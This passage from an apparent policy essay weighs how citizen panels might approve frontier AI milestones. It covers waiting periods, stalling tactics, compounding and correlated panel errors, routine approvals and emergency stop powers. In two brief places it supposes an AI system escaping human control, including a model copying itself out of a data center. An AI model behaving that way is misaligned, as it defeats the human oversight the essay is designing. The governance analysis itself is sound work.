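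Five 13-week stops would take 15 months, while five assemblies at the usual pace would take about four and a half years. The mathematician Olle Häggström does a similar calculation for Anthropic's 14-day waiting periods in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). If, after six more generations of models, no one could stop them, the waiting periods would have added 84 days. Häggström thinks the company should abandon the project instead.

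Amodei thinks a 15-month stop in the United States might be too long if China kept going. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so probably requires an international agreement. The AI Futures Project points out that a stop in the United States would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and fewer methods to steal. Nobody has shown that this effect would be large enough that 15 months would not be too long.

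### If no verdict comes

Because building stays illegal if a panel reaches no verdict, opponents would have a reason to stall, perhaps by boycotting the panel or suing over the briefing. The law could require a replacement panel, drawn from reserves, to consider the same evidence for six weeks. If that panel also reached no verdict, the developer would have to apply again, and a missed deadline would never count as permission.

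Under the June order, by contrast, a developer that takes part gives the government access for at most 30 days and can then go ahead, and the order rules out its own use to create any licensing requirement. Officials had earlier considered a 90-day review, according to Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*. Anthropic likewise adopted 14 days, though its chief executive had recommended 60 to 90. There would be the same pressure to shorten a panel's 13 weeks, so the law should set a minimum that officials can't reduce for a particular company.

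### How mistakes add up over five votes

Suppose that a developer needs five approvals, that it deserves all of them, and that each panel has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing. The chance of at least one wrongful refusal is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

A wrongful refusal does limited harm because the developer can apply again. If each refusal delayed the project by six months and each new panel had the same 10% chance of error, wrongful refusals would add a little over three months on average.

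Now suppose that the developer deserves none of the approvals, and that each panel has a 20% chance of wrongly giving one. If the panels' errors are independent, the chance of five wrongful approvals in a row is

0.2⁵ = 0.03%, or about 1 in 3,000

This calculation depends almost entirely on the assumption that the panels' errors are independent. Suppose all five panels rely on the same briefing, which has a one-in-five chance of missing something important. If it does, each panel wrongly approves 90% of the time, and otherwise only 2.5% of the time. Each panel still has a 20% chance of error overall, but the chance of five wrongful approvals in a row is now about 12%, more than 350 times what it would be if the errors were independent. New members don't help much if they hear from the same experts and read the same safety reports. Each panel should therefore have a briefing written by a new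 team, and at least some examiners who had no part in the previous vote.

Even with independent panels, the 1 in 3,000 figure applies only if the system was too dangerous at all five milestones. If it became dangerous only at the last one, the four earlier approvals would be correct but would offer no protection, and the chance of disaster would depend on a single panel with a 20% chance of error. This is a good reason to make approval hardest to win at the last vote.

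Holding several panels at once would reduce both wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals. If three independent panels considered each milestone and the majority decided, the chance of a wrongful refusal would fall from 10% to about 3%, and the chance of at least one wrongful refusal in five votes would fall from 41% to 13%. The chance of a wrongful approval at a given milestone would fall by about half, to 10%.

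Vergne's juries would need a different rule because each has its own subject. If all four had to approve and each wrongly refused 10% of the time, a deserving developer would be wrongly refused on 34% of its applications, and at least once over five milestones in 88% of cases. It would be more sensible for the juries to report their findings to the meta-jury, which would take the only binding vote.

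### When approval becomes routine

Grand juries suggest that citizens may rarely refuse when officials bring them case after case. Using a new panel for each application would avoid some of this because its members wouldn't be tired, but the witnesses, journalists and campaign groups might be. An AI company can afford a permanent team to prepare applications, while its critics may struggle to find money and volunteers for a fifth campaign.

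A run of safe approvals would also make people careless. After four approvals without a disaster, the fifth panel would probably hear that the critics had been wrong every time. But the earlier systems were less capable, so their safety is only weak evidence that the next one will be safe.

Having few milestones would help keep each vote important. Five seems manageable, but a vote on every new model would probably become a formality within a year. Organizers could also check whether panels were still paying attention by giving practice panels an application with a serious flaw planted in the safety report. If most practice panels approved it, the real ones would need better briefings or more time. The practice votes would also provide a measured error rate to replace the invented 20%, although people might be less careful knowing their vote didn't count.

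### Setting limits in advance instead

Assemblies could set limits beforehand and review officials' conduct afterwards, instead of voting on each system. Members would decide how much risk society should accept. Specialists would diagnose technical faults, which takes speed and training, and officials would handle emergencies within the assembly's limits.

This would solve most of the timing problem and spare the public a long series of panels. It is clearly right for emergencies, because nobody could wait 13 weeks for a vote if a model were copying itself out of a data center.

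The weakness of having an assembly set limits is that somebody else has to apply them. Suppose an assembly decided that nobody may build a system with more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of escaping human control. Nobody can measure that chance, and AI researchers disagree widely about such risks. The official who chose which estimate to believe would in effect be deciding whether to permit superintelligence, probably under pressure from the companies and perhaps from the president. Reviewing officials' decisions afterwards is a good way to discipline them for ordinary mistakes, but a review would come too late if the mistake were irreversible.

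Officials could instead have the power to stop a company at any time, while only an assembly could let a company pass a milestone. Between milestones, officials would handle tests, incidents and minor upgrades within limits that an assembly had set.

Officials might abuse the power to order an emergency stop, for example by shutting down a company whose owner had criticized the government. A panel should therefore review every stop within 13 weeks. It could let the company resume work, but only up to the last milestone for which the company already had permission.
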